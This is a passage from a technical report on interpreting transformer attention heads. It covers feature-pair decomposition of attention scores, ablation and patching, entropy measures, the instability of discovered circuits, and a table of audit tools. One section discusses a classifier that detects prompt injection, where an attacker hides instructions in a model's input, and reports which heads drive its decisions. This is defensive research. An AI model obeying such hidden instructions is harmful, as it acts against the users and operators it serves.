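In a large model, each residual stream mixes information from many sources, which makes a raw $W_{QK}$ hard to read. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates each residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. They call these directions features and label each one by the texts on which it is active. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses features to split attention scores into parts.

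Suppose the query's residual stream is $\sum_a f_a u_a$ and the key's is $\sum_b g_b u_b$, where the $u$ are feature directions and $f_a$ and $g_b$ are their strengths. Then

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_{a,b} f_a\, g_b\; u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. In practice there are also terms for biases and for the autoencoder's reconstruction error.

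Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with a second "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Heads that attended from the second "Mary" back to "Sue" had high scores partly because a "Mary" feature in the query matched a "token after Mary" feature in the key. This is the induction match from the A B C A example. But the heads also matched features for the name of an aunt or uncle in both the query and the key, so the attention weight had at least two independent causes.

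They tested the second cause on a simpler prompt about "Aunt Sally". They removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys in a selected group of 3% to 10% of the model's heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and gave generic aunts' names instead. When they also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed less than half as many heads for the same effect, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

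The method also revealed pairs of heads that attend between the same tokens under opposite conditions. When the model had to judge whether a banana is yellow, some heads attended strongly from the colour to "banana" if the two matched, and others if the two did not match. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of both groups changed the model's answer from yes to no. An effective number of 1 would not show whether a head had found a match or a mismatch.

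A feature pair can add a lot to a score without affecting attention, because the softmax compares each key with the others and cancels whatever their scores share. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way of finding the comparisons that matter. The derivative of the softmax would help. If a feature changes the scores in a row by small amounts $ds_l$, the weight of key $j$ changes by

$$da_j = a_j\Big(ds_j - \sum_l a_l\, ds_l\Big)$$

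Other methods search for small subspaces within a head without a full set of features. *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) searches for low-dimensional signals that cause one token to attend to another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the query–key space into interpretable parts and reports how much of each attention score those parts leave unexplained.

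### Heads with more than one behaviour

Labeling a head by its behavior on one task can be misleading. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present an interactive tool for examining a head on many kinds of text. They found that many early induction heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku copy literal repeats, while later ones match more loosely. In a poem, one head attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The feature pairs showed that it had matched the "ee" sound at the ends of the lines. Its OV circuit copied the line break, as a literal induction head's would.

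Another head was already known to measure line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues found that it also connects the parts of long words and the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs. An average spread for this head would combine three unrelated behaviours.

Knowing what a behaviour is for doesn't always reveal its limits. All years from 1000 to 1999 have the same two-part form, and nothing in the attention patterns or feature pairs suggested that the head treated some of them differently. When the researchers tested each of these years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for the years 1000 to 1986.

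The hardest case was a head that often attended between places and people. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. This happened because countries and their own cities had similar residual streams, but the query and key matrices in the head's QK circuit reversed the relationship. The average cosine between a country's query and its cities' keys was −0.47.

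In one example from ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had written features for Zambia, the subject of the text, into the "a" position. Changing "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia" reduced the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. But many examples from ordinary text didn't clearly fit the explanation, so Luger and colleagues think it describes only part of what the head does.

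### Removing or replacing a head's output

Reading weights and features shows what a head can do, but not whether the model depends on it. The simplest test is head ablation, in which researchers replace the head's output with a fixed value.

The effect of an ablation depends on which fixed value replaces the head's output. Suppose one coordinate of the output averages 5 over many texts and is 5.2 on the current one. Zero ablation removes all 5.2, including the average of 5 that later layers may rely on. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average, so it removes only the 0.2 that is specific to this text. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results. They took the averages from sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names, which kept the grammar and removed the information about which name was repeated.

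Activation patching uses a second prompt instead of an average. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes the usual procedure.

1. Choose a clean prompt, on which the model behaves as expected, and a corrupted prompt that differs in the detail of interest.
2. Run the model on both and store the head's output from the clean run.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but insert the stored output at that head.
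4. Calculate how much of the original behaviour returns:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}{\ell_{\text{clean}} - \ell_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Here $\ell$ might be the score of the correct name minus the score of the wrong one. If $\ell$ is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −1.5 on the corrupted prompt and 1.0 after patching, the head has restored half the gap between the clean and corrupted values.

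Patching a head's output affects every later component that reads it. To isolate direct connections, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which replaces the output only along chosen routes. They first patched the routes from each head to the final prediction and found the name movers, then searched for heads that affected the name movers' queries. Working backwards, they found a circuit of 26 heads.

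### Does narrow attention show that a head matters?

*Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (Gupta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares attention entropy directly with ablation and patching. It studies TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts values in a table from labelled rows, and examines the three heads in each of the model's 18 layers that attend between groups of columns. The target is $ab + c$ in one task and the square of the sum of 50 numbers in the other.

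Two heads in the first layer had almost equally narrow attention. Entropy here is measured as a fraction of its maximum, and ablation effects are measured in standard deviations.

| Head in the first layer | Entropy, first task | Entropy, second task | Effect of ablation, first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0.22 | 0.22 | near zero |
| Head 2 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.076 |

The first task has only four groups of columns, so an entropy of 0.22 corresponds to about 1.4 equally weighted keys. Removing Head 2 had about five times the effect of removing either of the other heads at any layer. Narrow attention was therefore a poor guide to which of these two heads mattered more.

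Elsewhere, entropy and patching agreed better. Head 2's attention was narrowest in layer 6, counting from 0, and on the first task patching it there also restored the most. On the second task, its entropy had another low point at layer 13, where patching it had the largest effect, but the clean output moved the prediction further from its clean value. Gupta and colleagues report entropy for only five layers, and on the first task Head 2's entropy in layer 6 was just 0.01 below its entropy in layer 0. The agreement is at best a reason to examine those layers more closely.

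A different kind of importance score combines what a head writes with how much it writes. Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a model's input. Their score for head $h$ in layer $k$ is

$$S_{k,h} = \Delta_{k,h}\; C_{k,h}\; \alpha_k$$

where $\Delta$ is how far the head's output points towards "attack" rather than "benign", $C$ is the head's share of its layer's output and $\alpha$ is the layer's share of the total attention contribution. Despite its name, this influence score isn't an influence function in the statistical sense, since it includes no derivative or deletion.

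They removed the six highest-ranked heads for each type of correct decision and measured the fall in F1, a score that reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. F1 was 0.912 before any removal.

| Heads ranked on | Full score | Direction only | Size of contribution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected attacks | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Correctly accepted benign prompts | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

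The full score was best for attacks, but direction alone was better for benign prompts. Removing the six heads that the full score picked out for benign prompts caused only 9 more errors on about 20,000 benign prompts, but 138 more missed attacks, so these heads evidently weren't specific to benign decisions. The comparison includes no randomly chosen heads, so some of the damage may come from removing any six heads. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the effects are small because other heads compensate.

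### Predicting wrong answers from spread

Measures of spread have done better at predicting whether a model's answer is correct. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, calculate the following for each row:

$$1 - \sum_j a_j^2 = 1 - \frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the effective number of keys. The running example's weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give 0.46. They average the result over tokens and then over all heads, and treat a low value as a sign that the answer is correct.

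This quantity also equals $\sum_j a_j(1-a_j)$, the sum of each weight's sensitivity to its own score. From this, they suggest that training has settled the attention patterns behind well-learned associations, so a further update would hardly change them. In checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, the measure did fall slightly on the questions where the probability of the right answer had risen most. But the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches the head, which they didn't measure.

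The average had a mean AUROC of 0.736 across five models and five data sets, including trivia, medical questions and mathematics. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The best other training-free method scored 0.685. Results ranged from 0.632 for checking factual claims to 0.879 for mathematics. The signal was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities did better.

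A classifier trained on the separate values for each head reached 0.867 when tested on the same kind of questions, about the same as a classifier that used the model's hidden states. On a new data set, it did no better than the plain average.

These results show that spread carries information about a model's answers, but they don't identify a head that caused an error. Ostmeier and colleagues did not change any attention weights to see whether the answers improved. Answer length might also contribute to the results, since later tokens have more keys to attend to and a model may write more before giving a wrong answer. Comparing answers of equal length would test this.

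### The choice of baseline

Mechanistic methods also have weaknesses, including their dependence on the prompt or average used to replace the original activation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* points out that the corrupted prompt essentially defines the task in activation patching. If a piece of information is the same in the original and corrupted prompts, patching can't detect the parts of the model that process it.

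In a computer-code example from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so patching missed the part of the circuit that copied the name to the final token. Mean ablation found more complete circuits, but it can give later layers combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025), a circuit with only 0.43% of a model's connections reproduced 95% of an effect when tested with specially written prompts, but did poorly under both zero and mean ablation.

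Some corruptions also make the recovery percentages meaningless. In the second TabPFN task, Gupta and colleagues first replaced 25 of the 50 numbers with random ones. The target is the square of the total, so increases and decreases nearly cancelled on average. This left the denominator of the recovery formula close to zero, and large apparent effects changed with the random seed. They replaced this test with one that increased ten of the numbers by 3.

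### Circuits that change with the data and method

Researchers usually describe how a model performs a whole task by scoring every component or connection on many prompts and keeping the highest-scoring ones as a circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how stable these circuits are. When they calculated exact patching effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, which approximates these effects using gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

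They then drew new samples from the same data 100 times and searched for a circuit with each sample, using three tasks and three models. They measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts gave a higher average of 0.799.

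Changing the method could make a much larger difference. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they looked for the circuit that completes a year with a later one. Two versions of the same algorithm found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet the two circuits gave a different answer from the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. On the task with names, another pair of circuits had an index of 0.071, but both gave a different answer from the model on about 70% of prompts, so neither was a good explanation.

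Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on at least 100 resampled data sets and tentatively suggest a mean index of 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) goes further and tries to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when the data set changes by a limited amount.

A circuit may be stable across a task's prompts without being specific to that task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) studied six tasks in five models, treating each attention head and feed-forward block as one component. They took the top 10% of components for each prompt and defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared for at least half its prompts. Typically, 88.6% of a prompt's top components belonged to the task's circuit. But removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing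 another task's circuit.

A second search method gave a larger gap of 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for the first method's circuits for different tasks. The choice of method therefore affected the result more than the choice of task. Much of the overlap between tasks came from feed-forward blocks, so these figures describe whole circuits better than they describe heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, though, the few heads that all the tasks shared also had general-purpose roles.

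Splitting the feed-forward blocks into individual neurons made the circuits much more specific, but then only 3.9% of the neurons for a typical prompt belonged to the task's circuit. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation as with zero ablation.

### Cost and labour

Measuring a connection's effect exactly takes two forward passes per prompt. For 10,000 connections and 100 prompts, that is two million passes. Méloux and colleagues had enough compute for exact measurements only in GPT-2 small, on two tasks. Approximations take far less compute, but they sometimes fail. *Failure by Interference* (2025), a study of how models balance brackets in code, reports using full activation patching because attribution patching on connections didn't produce reasonably faithful circuits.

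People also have to interpret the results. Luger and colleagues suspect that one of their heads has a single general behaviour, attending to whatever the model has marked as relevant, but they couldn't describe it precisely enough to check it against every example. Smoothing measures need no such interpretation and take little compute once the attention weights are available, so an auditor can compute them for every head and reserve interventions for a few.

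### Tools for each audit question

The table lists common questions about a head and the tools that address each one. A dash means that no smoothing measure in this report answers the question.

| Question | Smoothing tool | Mechanistic tool | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many tokens does the head average over? | Effective number of keys, with entropy or the 90% count | Attention patterns on many texts | An average can hide different behaviours |
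| Which token's value can move the output most? | Leverage | – | A sink has high leverage but may contribute little |
| What happens if one token is unavailable? | Deletion formula, for one head's output | Attention knockout, for the prediction | Other tokens or heads may compensate |
| What does the head match? | – | QK circuit and feature pairs | The softmax also depends on competing keys |
| What does the head write? | Length of each contribution after $W_O$ | OV circuit | Later layers may ignore or cancel it |
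| Which earlier heads affect it? | – | Path patching; projection kernel for candidates | Overlapping weights don't prove use |
| Does the model depend on the head? | – | Ablation and activation patching | The result depends on the baseline |
| Which components perform a task? | – | Circuit search | Circuits can change with the sample and method |
| Is the model's answer likely to be wrong? | Spread averaged over all heads | Classifier trained on hidden states | A prediction doesn't locate the cause |
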